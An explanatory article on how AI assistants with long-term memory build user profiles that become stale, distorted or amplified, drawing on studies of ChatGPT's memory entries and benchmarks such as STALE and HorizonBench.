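# Stale and distorted user profiles in AI assistants that remember

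## What an agent's profile of its user is and how it can be wrong

Many AI assistants now keep a long-term memory of their users. Software around the language model records facts, habits and preferences from one conversation and adds some of them to the model's input in later ones, where they shape its answers and, if the assistant can book, buy or send things, its actions. A system's *profile* of a user, which engineers also call a user model, is everything the system stores or infers about that person and uses to decide how to act for them. A good profile saves users from having to explain themselves again in each conversation. If the profile is wrong, the assistant can act on a mistaken idea of a user who has given it no new instruction.

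Suppose a user mentions that they enjoy cycling to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, they say they broke a leg playing basketball and ask how to recover. Then they ask for a commute plan for the week. The message about the leg didn't mention bicycles or commuting, so an assistant that looks up how the user gets to work finds the bicycle and may well plan a week of cycling. A friend who had heard both remarks would suggest a taxi. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes this case in a test of assistants' memory.

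An agent's *principal* is the person it acts for. AI developers sometimes apply the word to several parties at once. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models ranks Anthropic first, then the businesses that deploy Claude, then end users. For a personal assistant's memory, the principal that matters is the user, because the profile describes only the user.

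A single belief in the profile, such as "commutes by bicycle" or "prefers short answers", is an *entry*. Every preference has a *scope*, the situations in which it holds, whether or not the system records it. For example, someone may want short answers at work but long ones about their health. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, lists scope among six properties that designers should check for each stored item. Two others are authority (what permits the item to influence an action) and actionability (whether the item is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment ready to execute). "Commutes by bicycle" is evidence about a routine, and the trouble in the cycling case begins when an agent treats it as a policy.

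### From a remark to an action

An agent's profile of its user is stored outside the model. Bronsdon (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* that when ChatGPT "remembers" that someone is vegetarian, a separate system has recorded the fact and passes it to each new conversation, while the model itself has learned nothing. A better model therefore still starts from whatever is in the record. There are five steps between the user's remark and the agent's action, and each can go wrong on its own.

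*Capture* is the choice of what to keep. The cycling remark was part of a request for gear, which is typical, since most people do not announce their preferences to a chatbot. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of directness, using hay fever as an example. A user can say outright that pollen makes them sneeze every spring. They can ask for help with an email that happens to mention sneezing and a meeting at a tea house instead of the park. Or they can describe watery eyes on windy days among the blossoms and ask for tablets that will not make them sleepy, without using the word "allergy".

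*Storage* makes the result persistent. *MemMachine* (2026) describes one such system, which keeps raw conversations separate from a profile memory held in an ordinary database. The profile memory stores what the user said alongside what the system concluded, including demographic details the user volunteered, stated preferences, professional background and behavioural patterns observed across sessions.

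*Rewriting* revises the profile as new material comes in. *AlpsBench* (2026), a test built on real dialogues, classifies each update as retaining, adding or modifying an entry. *From Passive Retrieval to Active Memory Navigation* (2026) gives a model the existing profile and the latest evidence, and tells it to write a revised profile of at most 2,000 characters, keep useful stable information and update outdated content when new evidence supports the change. These instructions are sensible, but they make retention the default. If a user mentions a broken leg, the model will treat it as evidence about their commute only if it connects the two. Some products also run background synthesis, which rereads past conversations and rewrites the profile between chats. Bronsdon reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic introduced it in 2026 under the name "dreaming".

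*Retrieval* selects the entries or past messages that the model receives when it answers. Many systems select by similarity of meaning, so a request for a commute plan is more likely to retrieve a remark about cycling to work than one about basketball.

*Action* is what the model then does, and even a correct entry that has been retrieved may not affect it. Feng and colleagues give the example of an assistant that correctly stores a user's peanut allergy but later recommends pad thai topped with crushed peanuts. The best of the 16 systems they tested acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall when asked.

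Recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or articles that a person sees, work the same way. *KVUse* (2026) studies a system in which one path updates the current profile with the user's newest interactions, and another uses the profile to score a candidate item's relevance. People can click only on what the system shows them, so the scores help determine which interactions it captures next.

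Let s_t stand for the user's true state at time t, meaning their health, whereabouts, routines and wishes. The agent never observes s_t. It receives messages at irregular intervals, usually because the user needs something. Each message reveals part of the state, in words that also depend on the user's mood and purpose. Chao and colleagues compare the task to the hidden Markov model, a standard mathematical description of estimating a changing condition from incomplete signals. The system forms b_t, its current belief about the user, from the previous profile and the newest message. The agent then chooses an action a_t based on b_t or, strictly, on the part of b_t that it retrieves.

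On the day of the commute request, the user's actual state, s_t, includes a broken leg, while the agent's profile, b_t, includes a bicycle. A cycling plan may be the best choice given b_t, but its value to the user depends on s_t.

### Instructions, stated preferences and inferences

Entries also differ in how much they permit an agent to do. "Plan my trip by bus this week" is an instruction for the current task. "I like to cycle when it's dry" is a standing preference the user has stated. "Wants a cycling holiday" is an inference that a system might draw from a few questions about gear, and the user may never have considered one.

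OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, assigns instructions to levels of authority. Higher levels override lower ones, and within a level a later instruction supersedes an earlier one that it contradicts. If the user says "by bus this week", that therefore supersedes anything they said about cycling last year. The document also lets contextual cues or the user's history change some of the model's default behaviours, while others change only on an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts tone and style in the first group and truthfulness and objectivity in the second, because the latter "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". An assistant may therefore shorten an answer because it infers that the user likes brevity, but it may not be less truthful because the user seems to like agreement.

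These rules cover the model's conduct; memory, as OpenAI notes in the same post, is part of the product around the model. Still, one of the *Model Spec*'s examples shows how an assistant can let the user check an inference before acting on it. A user asks the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. The assistant lists what it intends to do, including a budget of $4,000 and the assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and waits for approval before it books anything.

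The example suggests a reasonable division of authority. An instruction permits the action it names. A stated preference can settle details that the user left open, within its scope. An inference justifies a suggestion, a question, or a choice that is easy to undo. But storage tends to erase these differences. "Prefers non-stop flights" looks the same in a database whether the user stated it as a rule, said it about one trip with a small child, or merely took three non-stop flights in a row. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored preference can silently set the defaults of a tool call, the command by which a model operates other software. If the preference was only a guess, the model then acts on it as if the user had given an instruction.

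### Stale, distorted and amplified entries

A *stale* entry was once true of the user but no longer matches their current state, s_t. The bicycle is one example. Bronsdon gives another from his own work. Two weeks after he first gave his agent a persistent memory, it told him that a vendor approval was still pending, though he had cleared it a week earlier. In both cases the system recorded the entry correctly but missed a later change. Such changes can be hard to catch because the new information may never mention the entry it makes false. Deleting a stale entry isn't always the right repair, since it can become true again, as when a user's leg heals and they go back to cycling.

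A *distorted* entry was already wrong when it was stored. Someone between jobs asks for the cheapest hotel on one trip, and the profile records "prefers budget hotels", turning a request about that trip into a general preference. Other distorted entries record things the user never said. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) illustrates this with an acquaintance who learns that you are a software engineer, went rock climbing last weekend and have a cat that knocked over your coffee, and who then tells others that you live in a minimalist apartment and are probably single.

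In one study, 12 models received three facts about each of 150 invented people and did tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or writing a dating profile. A separate model judged every claim they made about the person. Depending on the model, between 35 and 49 percent of the claims went beyond what the three facts supported. These figures don't estimate how many entries in a working memory are false, because a correct guess still counted as unsupported and one task, describing an apartment the user had never mentioned, almost required invention. They do show how readily models add unsupported details about a person, and any of those details could be stored. An assistant that waits for news of a change before correcting an entry won't catch these errors, because nothing about the user has changed.

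An *amplified* entry became dominant because the agent acted on it. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sketches how this can begin. A user vents frustration about immigration, and the assistant remembers it. When the user later asks for local news, the assistant repeatedly suggests negative stories about foreigners. If the user reads a few of them and the system logs the reading as interest, the entry gains support that the assistant produced. Part of the evidence for b_t now comes from earlier actions and only indirectly from s_t. The underlying preference may be real, in which case the error is in how much weight the profile gives it. Amplification can also act on an entry that is already stale or distorted, which makes a mistaken belief look better confirmed with every use.

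### Errors that leave nothing to see

When an assistant only answers questions, the user can see its mistakes. Someone with a leg in plaster who reads a plan for five days of cycling will object, which gives the assistant new evidence. But an agent that has already renewed the user's bike-hire subscription has spent money before the user could object. The *Model Spec* lists purchases, sent emails and deleted files among the side effects that call for care, and asks the assistant to favour steps it can easily reverse. In one example, a user wants to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional mail. The recommended reply offers to show a list of newsletters unopened for months before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. The agent is inferring that the user doesn't read the newsletters because they are unopened, and the list lets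 the user correct that inference if it is wrong.

Filtering is harder to check than spending. When an agent narrows forty hotels to three, or decides which messages deserve attention, a wrong entry in the profile can cause it to omit something the user would have wanted. The user's *exposure*, the set of options the system showed them, doesn't include the omitted hotel. They may happily pick one of the three, and their choice will look like approval of the shortlist.

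Tan and colleagues measured this kind of narrowing. They took preferences from real conversations with chatbots and wrote 1,000 open-ended questions on related subjects, each set in a different situation from the one where the preference came up. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those that gave the user essentially the same thing. They measured the spread across groups as the entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in a group. H is 0 if all ten answers fall into one group and 1 if they split evenly between two. Across six models and five memory mechanisms, H was on average 34 percent lower with memory than without it. The share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group rose from about 6 percent to about 34 percent.

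By contrast, giving the model the entire conversation history left the average spread almost unchanged. Most of the narrowing therefore seems to come from extracting and retrieving preferences, which separates a single remark from everything else the user has said. A narrower range is not in itself an error, and some users will welcome it. But answering these questions did not require the stored preference, and a user who asks once sees only one answer and cannot know which other answers have become rare.

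### What a profile is worth

An assistant with no memory could also recommend the peanuts, because it would not know about the allergy unless the user mentioned it in each conversation. Ding and colleagues argue that persistence lets an agent avoid repeating work, adapt to a particular person or project, and improve with experience without retraining.

An agent without a profile still makes assumptions about its user. The *Model Spec* tells the assistant to assume, when a request is ambiguous, that the user has goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person. Removing the profile replaces b_t with a guess about people in general, and that guess serves a user worse the more they differ from the average.

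*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with different kinds of memory, and with none, in simulated tasks where the correct choice reversed partway through. After the reversal, an agent that kept every old entry active succeeded 21 percent of the time, one with no memory 31 percent, and one that retired contradicted entries 95 percent. On a separate stream of changing user preferences, the agent that kept everything fell to 14 percent after the reversal, while the agent with no memory scored 84 percent and the one that retired and tested entries scored 87 percent. Over that whole stream, the best memory did no better than no memory. The simulations ran on fixed programs instead of language models, so the no-memory scores reflect how often the default choice happened to be right.

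Zhou and colleagues also state that memory does net harm when the chance that retrieval brings up an outdated value, multiplied by the chance that the agent follows it, exceeds the benefit from entries that are still valid. The balance can differ between entries in the same profile, because forgetting an allergy could put the user in hospital, while forgetting a favourite font would matter very little.

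## How remarks become profile entries

Users write very little of their own profiles. They ask an assistant about a trip or a job application, and the software around the model selects what to keep and rewords it. ChatGPT is the best-documented case, because OpenAI has described three generations of its memory and researchers have obtained thousands of entries it stored about real users.

### From saved notes to a written profile

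OpenAI announced a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024 (Gaertner, *A Durable Synthesis of You*, 2026). *Dreaming*, OpenAI's own history of the feature, dates the launch to April 2024. The first version kept a list of "saved memories", short notes such as "User prefers concise answers". The model could write notes only during a conversation, and OpenAI says it relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember that the user was travelling to Singapore in July. In later chats, it couldn't use anything it hadn't written down. The notes stayed the same while users' lives changed, and OpenAI acknowledges that they tended to go stale.

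On April 10, 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's memory could now "reference all of your past chats" as well as the notes (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, 2025). OpenAI dates the first version of dreaming, its background synthesis, to this release, a year earlier than Bronsdon does. That version picked out material that might be useful later, including context mentioned in passing. It supplemented the notes for the next year, but OpenAI says it never worked well enough to replace them.

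The system that OpenAI released in June 2026 relies mainly on dreaming. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile that the system updates in the background, with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. ChatGPT still keeps saved notes too. OpenAI's help page on memory also lists archived chats, stored files and connected apps as places that can hold remembered information. According to a reply to chiemi_baba in *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, the summary that users can read may not cover everything.

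Rewriting entries can keep a profile current as time passes. OpenAI's example is an entry that reads "You're going to Singapore in July" before the trip and "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after it. Without that change, ChatGPT might recommend late-night food in Singapore to someone who has already flown home. But the date alone doesn't show that the trip happened. If the user cancelled it without telling ChatGPT, the update would replace a correct entry about a plan with a false claim that the user went.

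OpenAI's own tests show large gains. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's score for recalling facts about the user rose from 41.5 percent with the 2024 system to 67.9 percent in 2025 and 82.8 percent in 2026. Its score for following preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent over the same period; Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the 2025 score as 55.3 percent. On questions whose answer depends on how much time has passed, the score rose from 52.2 to 75.1 percent in the last year, so the newest system still fails about a quarter of them. All three tests grade ChatGPT's answers, so a false profile entry lowers a score only if a question touches on it. The scores therefore don't measure how much of a typical profile is true.

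Anthropic's assistant, Claude, also gathers its memories into a summary. In the launch text that Willison quotes, Anthropic said the feature would focus on users' professional context and work patterns, and that Claude would keep a separate memory for each project. This roughly limits where each entry applies, so an instruction about one client's documents stays out of work for another client. Claude now files what it remembers under labels such as "Education" and "Food".

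Google's Gemini started with notes that users wrote themselves. Gaertner dates this feature, "Saved info", to November 2024 and quotes Google's description of it as "a user manual, designed by you". Google added references to past chats in February 2025, and Gemini now infers much of its information about users from those chats and their other activity on Google, without showing them a summary of its conclusions. In March 2026, Google released a tool for importing memories from other assistants. The user asks the old assistant for a summary of what it has stored and pastes the text into Gemini. The summary doesn't include the original conversations, so if "prefers budget hotels" came from a remark about one trip, Gemini has no way to check that.

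### What ChatGPT stored about real users

European data protection law lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this right in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* to see what ChatGPT remembers. Eighty users from Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies, requested their ChatGPT data from OpenAI and donated it to the researchers. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe.

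The donated files record every call ChatGPT made to its memory tool. The researchers found 2,050 entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 users, and traced each one back to the message that triggered it. The conversations contained 22,971 user messages, so ChatGPT wrote an entry after roughly one message in eleven.

Only 84 of the entries, or 4 percent, followed a message with a phrase such as "remember", "store" or "add to memory". ChatGPT started the other 96 percent on its own. A keyword search will miss requests in unusual wording, but it would have to miss a great many to change this result substantially. The Decoder says the original feature saved only what users told it to save, whereas most of these entries were unrequested. OpenAI's documentation permits this when a detail seems useful for later conversations.

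In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella reports the same pattern in a larger collection of 12,112 entries from 766 of the some 1,200 people who had donated their ChatGPT data. A language model labelled the entries and found signs of an explicit request in 0.6 percent of them. About 65 percent contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user likes to work. Garimella also had the model mark each entry as stated or inferred and look for contradictions within each user's list. Those labels are directly relevant to accuracy, but the post doesn't report how many entries were stated or inferred, or how many contradictions the model found.

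Dash and colleagues found that 52 percent of their entries had psychological content, meaning they mentioned a mental state such as a belief, emotion or desire. Some are intimate, such as one that records a user's "fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". Most are milder than the word "psychological" suggests, because 73 percent of these entries contained a desire, which includes everyday preferences and goals, and only 14 percent contained an emotion.

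The study used word overlap to measure how well entries were grounded in what the user had said. On average, 84 percent of the words in an entry also appeared somewhere in the user's history, but only 47 percent appeared in the message that had triggered the entry. The history also included ChatGPT's own earlier entries about the same person, so an entry could score well by repeating an old mistake.

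As a second measure, a language model rated 77 percent of the entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported or contradicted. Some of the low ratings may be too low, since the model doing the rating couldn't see files that users had uploaded. In other cases, ChatGPT was guessing. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, but the user could have been making a playlist for someone else.

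An entry can pass both tests and still mislead, because neither checks how long a statement holds or where it applies. In one entry that the judge rated a good paraphrase, ChatGPT recorded that a user was preparing for a job interview. The entry was right that day, but it had no date, so a later reader couldn't tell from it that the interview was over. An entry can also lose the scope of a remark. If someone asks for a cheap hotel in Lyon and the entry reads "wants cheap hotels", nearly every word matches, but the entry omits that the request was for Lyon.

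All of these entries come from the older system of notes, so the percentages may not hold for the prose profile. The study would also be harder to repeat on the new system, where a background process writes a paragraph from dozens of chats. No single message triggers the paragraph, so an auditor has to search the whole history for its source.

### How the meaning changes

A stricter test is whether the earlier conversation supports everything an entry asserts. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, break each entry into its separate claims and the links between them. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" asserts that the user moved to Boston, that the user had a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move. The entry counts as supported only if the earlier conversation supports all three.

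Liu and Zhao applied this test to 400 entries that memory-writing software produced from two public collections of long test conversations. Many entries looked unsupported when the checkers saw only the passages the software had cited, but a wider search of the conversation found support for about 60 percent of those. Roughly a fifth of all the entries still failed. Language models did most of the labelling, and human reviewers agreed with them on 96 percent of a sample.

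One of the failures reads "Tim has been learning to play the violin for about four months". Tim had said that he was learning the violin and, in answer to a question about the piano, that he had been playing for about four months. The software attached the piano's duration to the violin. A word-overlap measure would give this entry a high score, and it passed Liu and Zhao's check when the checkers saw only the cited passages.

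Other entries recorded plans as facts. One described a woman who hoped to set up a sports academy as someone who "is actively building" one. Another recorded that a man had done bodywork on his car, when he had done engine swaps and was now learning about bodywork. An agent relying on the first entry might start looking for premises when the user wanted, at most, to talk about an idea.

The software can also lose context when it combines remarks from different conversations. Sam, another user in the test data, said he was still learning to draw and, separately, that his new phone had frustrated him. The resulting entry described his "occasional frustration with his progress" in drawing. An assistant might offer him encouragement or easier exercises for a difficulty he never had.

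*Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) describes a memory system as a compressor that developers tune for short entries, fast responses and accurate retrieval. All three goals reward dropping words that don't carry the answer, such as hedges, dates and attributions, which may be why these details are the first to go. The paper cites an earlier labelled collection of entries in which 55 percent of those drawn from conversational hearsay had lost any sign of how certain the claim was, compared with 7 percent for business email. Personal assistants get most of their material from conversation.

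In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested what happens when an agent acts on such an entry. The agent had to grant or refuse requests for access to a computer system, and a user had mentioned in passing that a colleague, Alice, was now an administrator. Two widely used memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned the remark into a flat statement of fact in every trial, while a simpler store that kept each message word for word never did. When the agent read that Alice was an administrator, which was false, all five models wrongly granted 81 percent of the requests. When it read that she was "probably" one, the rate fell to between 0 and 40 percent, depending on the model.

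These were small, constructed tests, and access rights are very different from hotel preferences. But the same loss could easily affect a personal profile. If "I might move to Lisbon next year" is stored as "is moving to Lisbon", the agent has no reason to ask before it starts looking at flats.

A passing mood can become a trait in the same way, as when one anxious remark before an exam turns into "is an anxious person". Tan and colleagues needed a set of stored preferences for their study of narrowed answers. They tried to prevent this error by instructing their extraction model not to store momentary emotions, one-off requests, facts about other people, or anything it couldn't support with a quotation from the user. The same instructions allowed inferred traits, so the model still had to judge whether a bad week revealed anything lasting. A quotation also doesn't show how widely a preference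 applies. The person who asked for a cheap hotel in Lyon may not want one on every trip.

Requests on behalf of someone else caused no such trouble in the one direct test, from *HabitusMem* (2026). In the test, a user says that they have got into jasmine tea lately, and later mentions buying some as a birthday present for their sister. The researchers ran ten versions of this story, each on a different topic, with two models writing the entries, and every entry about the gift correctly named the sister. The test was easy in two respects. The user said outright whom the present was for, whereas people who ask for gift ideas, or for help with a friend's symptoms, often leave that out. The user had also already expressed an interest in the same thing, so an entry attributing that interest to them wouldn't have been wrong.

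### What repeated rewriting does

A model that stores remarks as a list of notes has one chance to distort each remark, but a model that keeps revising a profile has another chance at every revision, when it may be working from its own earlier wording. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mild preference grows a little stronger at each rewriting, until the agent does something the user never wanted. Several experiments have measured related effects.

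Liu and Zhao followed entries through repeated rounds in which a model extracted and merged its own notes. They counted timing errors, about when something happened, and status errors, about whether it was planned, uncertain or real. With Google's Gemma model, timing errors rose from 8 percent of entries at first extraction to 70 percent by the fourth round, and status errors rose from 16 to 78 percent. With Alibaba's Qwen model, both rates ended above 90 percent. They caution that other conditions also changed between rounds, including the writer's settings and the set of entries, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase.

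Details also disappear. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) placed 20 specific requirements in an 88-turn conversation about a software project, then had a model summarise the conversation, continue the work and summarise the summary. The share of requirements still correct was 91 percent after one round, 62 percent after two and 46 percent after three. The losses included a client's veto on a database and a legally required server location. The model continued with default choices and gave no sign that anything was missing.

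The loss is milder in real sessions, but uneven. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 sessions between users and agents in which the software had replaced a long working history with a summary. The next summary kept about 81 percent of the 269 constraints that users had given, but it dropped instructions about how to work or what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can work out what to build from the files it has already made, but those files don't record that the user wanted to approve each purchase. Many of the preferences in a personal profile are also about how to work or what to avoid.

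The most careful attempt to find the cause concerns a different sort of memory, the lessons an agent writes for itself after solving problems. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without memory. They let it write lessons from the correct solutions and update those lessons after each puzzle. Its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 54 percent. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved every puzzle. The information was the same in both cases, so the repeated updating probably caused the drop.

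A further experiment on a longer stream of puzzles restricted what the model could do at each update and measured its accuracy after 400 steps.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
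| Keep the full records of past attempts and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Banning rewriting helped, and hiding the earlier lessons helped more, apparently because mistakes in old lessons influenced the new ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that rewriting tended to remove the conditions under which a lesson applied. For a user's preference, that would mean losing the record of when it applies. The problem also affected stronger models. Four recent models with full control over their own memory all improved at first and then declined, and GPT-5.5 ended at 68 percent, ten points below its score with no memory.

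These numbers can't predict error rates in a profile because, unlike a puzzle, a user's taste in hotels has no single right answer. But they are a reason to ask whether a product's background process goes back to the original chats each time, which should be safer than mostly editing its previous text. OpenAI says that dreaming draws on the chat history, but doesn't say how much each new version of the profile depends on the last. Keeping the full history isn't a complete solution because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it grows without limit.

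Rewriting a profile could remove unsupported guesses as well as add them. Sun and colleagues examined this in a small trial in which 12 models each maintained a profile over eight rounds of conversation. Nine models added inferred attributes at a steady rate of roughly 5 to 15 per round, and the five that added them fastest removed at most 5 percent of their earlier guesses. Two other models discarded 70 to 82 percent. The trial used only two invented users, and its instructions were to preserve existing attributes, so some of the accumulation came from models following those instructions. A product with similar instructions would probably behave similarly.

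Another possible safeguard is to have a second model check each entry before the system saves it. Liu and Zhao tried this with three models and found that the models let through between 59 and 90 percent of the unsupported entries, even with access to the wider conversation. When the researchers asked for more thorough checks by adding four statements to verify, all true, Gemma's acceptance of valid entries fell from 93 percent to 3 percent, while Qwen's hardly changed. Rejecting a valid entry can do as much damage as keeping a bad one. In a separate test, replacing a correct entry with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points on questions that the distortion affected. Removing a correct entry raised it by 93 points or more on questions that depended on that entry.

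## Why outdated entries outlast the preference

Even if an assistant records a remark faithfully and keeps its wording through every revision, the entry can become false when the user's life changes. OpenAI designed its background synthesis partly to keep memory current, but a system can update an entry only if it detects the change, which depends heavily on how the user mentions it.

Sometimes the user states the change, as in "I've stopped cycling to work and take the bus now". Here the user names the old routine, says it has ended and gives its replacement. The sentence also shares words with the stored entry, so a search for related entries will probably find the right one.

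An *implied change* is one that the user never states but that follows from an event they mention, as when the broken leg rules out the cycling commute. The assistant has to work out which stored entries depend on a healthy leg, decide that the cycling entry doesn't hold for now, and apply that decision when, weeks later, the user asks about travel.

### Two kinds of implied change

Chao and colleagues, whose STALE benchmark includes the cycling case, call this problem *implicit conflict* and define it by two conditions. First, the new message, combined with ordinary knowledge of the world, must make an earlier belief about the user false. They write this as m_n ⊨_K ¬v_o(a), where m_n is the new message, K is world knowledge, and v_o is the old value of the attribute a. Second, the user must never have openly cancelled the old belief, so a message containing "I no longer" or "actually, I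 now" would disqualify a case.

In some conflicts, both messages concern the same attribute, such as where the user lives. For example, a user who has said they live in Seattle later talks about getting the utilities connected in a new Portland apartment. The second message makes the first out of date without mentioning Seattle.

In a knock-on conflict, the new message changes one attribute, and that change affects another. The broken leg changes the user's health, which changes how they can get to work. In a harder example, a user has grown used to the pace of life in Portland and later complains that dry heat drove a bark scorpion into their boot. Bark scorpions live in deserts, so the user has probably left Oregon, though they could be on holiday. A sensible assistant would check where the user lives now.

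### Three questions about the same change

STALE contains 400 scenarios, half of each kind. Language models wrote them, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. In each scenario, the old remark and the new one appear in separate short conversations, mixed in with unrelated chats for a total of 50. The full history is about 150,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

The researchers then asked the assistant three questions, in separate sessions. The first is directly about the old belief, such as "does the user still commute by cycling?" The second presupposes it, as in "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" The third is an ordinary request, such as "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?", which doesn't mention the bicycle or the leg, though a good answer still has to account for the injury.

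In the table below, the first figure in each pair is for same-attribute conflicts and the second is for knock-on conflicts. LightMem is a memory system that stores and retrieves extracts from past conversations, used here with the model GPT-4o-mini. The other rows show models that received the conversation history itself.

| System | Direct question | Question presupposing the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
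|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| LightMem with GPT-4o-mini | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the existing systems, at 55.2 percent. On same-attribute conflicts, it identified 92 percent of the changes when asked directly. But when a question was phrased as if the old fact were still true, only 30 percent of its answers were acceptable, because it often accepted the outdated premise despite being able to identify the change.

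This drop probably overstates the danger in ordinary use. If a user who once broke a leg says "since I ride every day", the remark is evidence that the leg has healed. STALE avoids this reading by phrasing the question in the third person, as if it came from someone who had missed the news, but in practice most such assumptions would come from the user. The ordinary requests are closer to what people ask an assistant, and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled them correctly in 71 percent of same-attribute cases and 55 percent of knock-on cases.

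A language model graded the answers. Its grades matched those of human graders on 95.8 percent of a sample of 240. Most of its errors came from grading too strictly, especially on the ordinary requests, so the true scores on those requests may be somewhat higher.

### Evidence that the system finds and ignores

Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, the strongest of the five existing memory systems they tested on STALE, often failed even when it retrieved the new message. That message was among its top 20 search results for about 78 percent of the direct questions and of the questions that presupposed the old fact, and for about 68 percent of the ordinary requests. Even with the message available, the model failed 56 percent of the direct questions, 79 percent of the ordinary requests and 99 percent of the questions that presupposed the old fact.

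One user in the test had been based in Seattle and later described settling into a new place in Austin. When asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, the assistant correctly answered that they had moved to Austin. But it still supplied neighbourhood resources in Seattle when asked for them. In the search for that request, the old Seattle entry ranked first and the highest-ranked entry about Austin was tenth.

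Another user once wanted to seal their windows against coastal damp. Later they mentioned sweeping red grit off stucco and checking the drip emitters for their agave, which suggests they were now living in a desert. When they asked what to prioritise around the house in the current climate, the assistant retrieved both sets of facts and recommended sealing the windows against moisture.

The errors began when LightMem stored the new evidence. It compared each new item with the three most similar entries, which included the old evidence about 60 percent of the time, but it marked only 3.3 percent of those old entries as needing an update. The rest stayed in memory alongside the facts that had made them false, and nothing in the store indicated which to follow.

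### How often life events change preferences

In every STALE scenario, the old belief has become false. An assistant that hears about a new job or a move can't assume that the user's stored preferences are outdated, because many events don't change what a person prefers.

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to measure how often preferences change. Each time, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences on topics such as food, daily rhythms and attitudes to risk. They also named something new they expected to do within two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated the same six preferences again.

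The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this measure, 17.5 percent of 470 events changed preferences (95 percent confidence interval: 13.2 to 21.9 percent). The ratings that moved shifted by 3.64 points on average, more than half the scale. The share of events counted depends heavily on the cut-off, rising to 45.7 percent at two points and falling to 6.6 percent at four.

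The estimate doesn't subtract the normal variation in people's ratings, so the events may not have caused all of these shifts. Participants also chose preferences they expected the event to affect, which probably raises the estimate. On the other hand, an experience planned two weeks ahead is often less significant than a divorce or a diagnosis. The sample was also narrow, since 159 of the 160 participants reported ages between 18 and 39, and 87 percent worked in data annotation or AI training.

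If the 17.5 percent figure is even roughly right, an assistant that replaced every related entry whenever a user mentioned an event would be wrong most of the time. The event is a good reason to doubt an entry, but the assistant usually needs more evidence to tell what the user prefers now. How fast an entry should fade without any new information is a separate question.

### A test with the old preference among the answers

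Li and colleagues used these estimates to build simulated users whose preferences change. Their software keeps a hidden record of each user's preferences and generates six months of conversations from it. Each life event has a 15 percent chance of changing a linked group of two to five preferences. When that happens, a short conversation mentions the event without stating the new preferences, though later conversations may express them. Because the software controls when each preference changes, the researchers know the intended answer to every question, which they couldn't know from real chat logs.

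In one history, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia asks for comfort after a breakup in September and enjoys the assistant's stories. Over the next two months, she goes through a restaurant fire and receives a national heritage award, and her recorded preference changes from stories to step-by-step plans. In December, the night before a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt". The model must choose the best of five replies, and the intended one gives her three steps for the debate. The reply based on her old preference begins a story about an advocate walking to City Hall at dawn. The other three offer reflective questions, quick tips and sympathy.

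People can usually infer a new preference, such as a taste for numbered steps, from such events when shown the right conversation. To test this, the researchers showed three people the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event for each of 60 questions. The majority picked the intended new preference 86.7 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. On the remaining questions, about one in eight, most of them did not pick the answer that the benchmark counts as correct.

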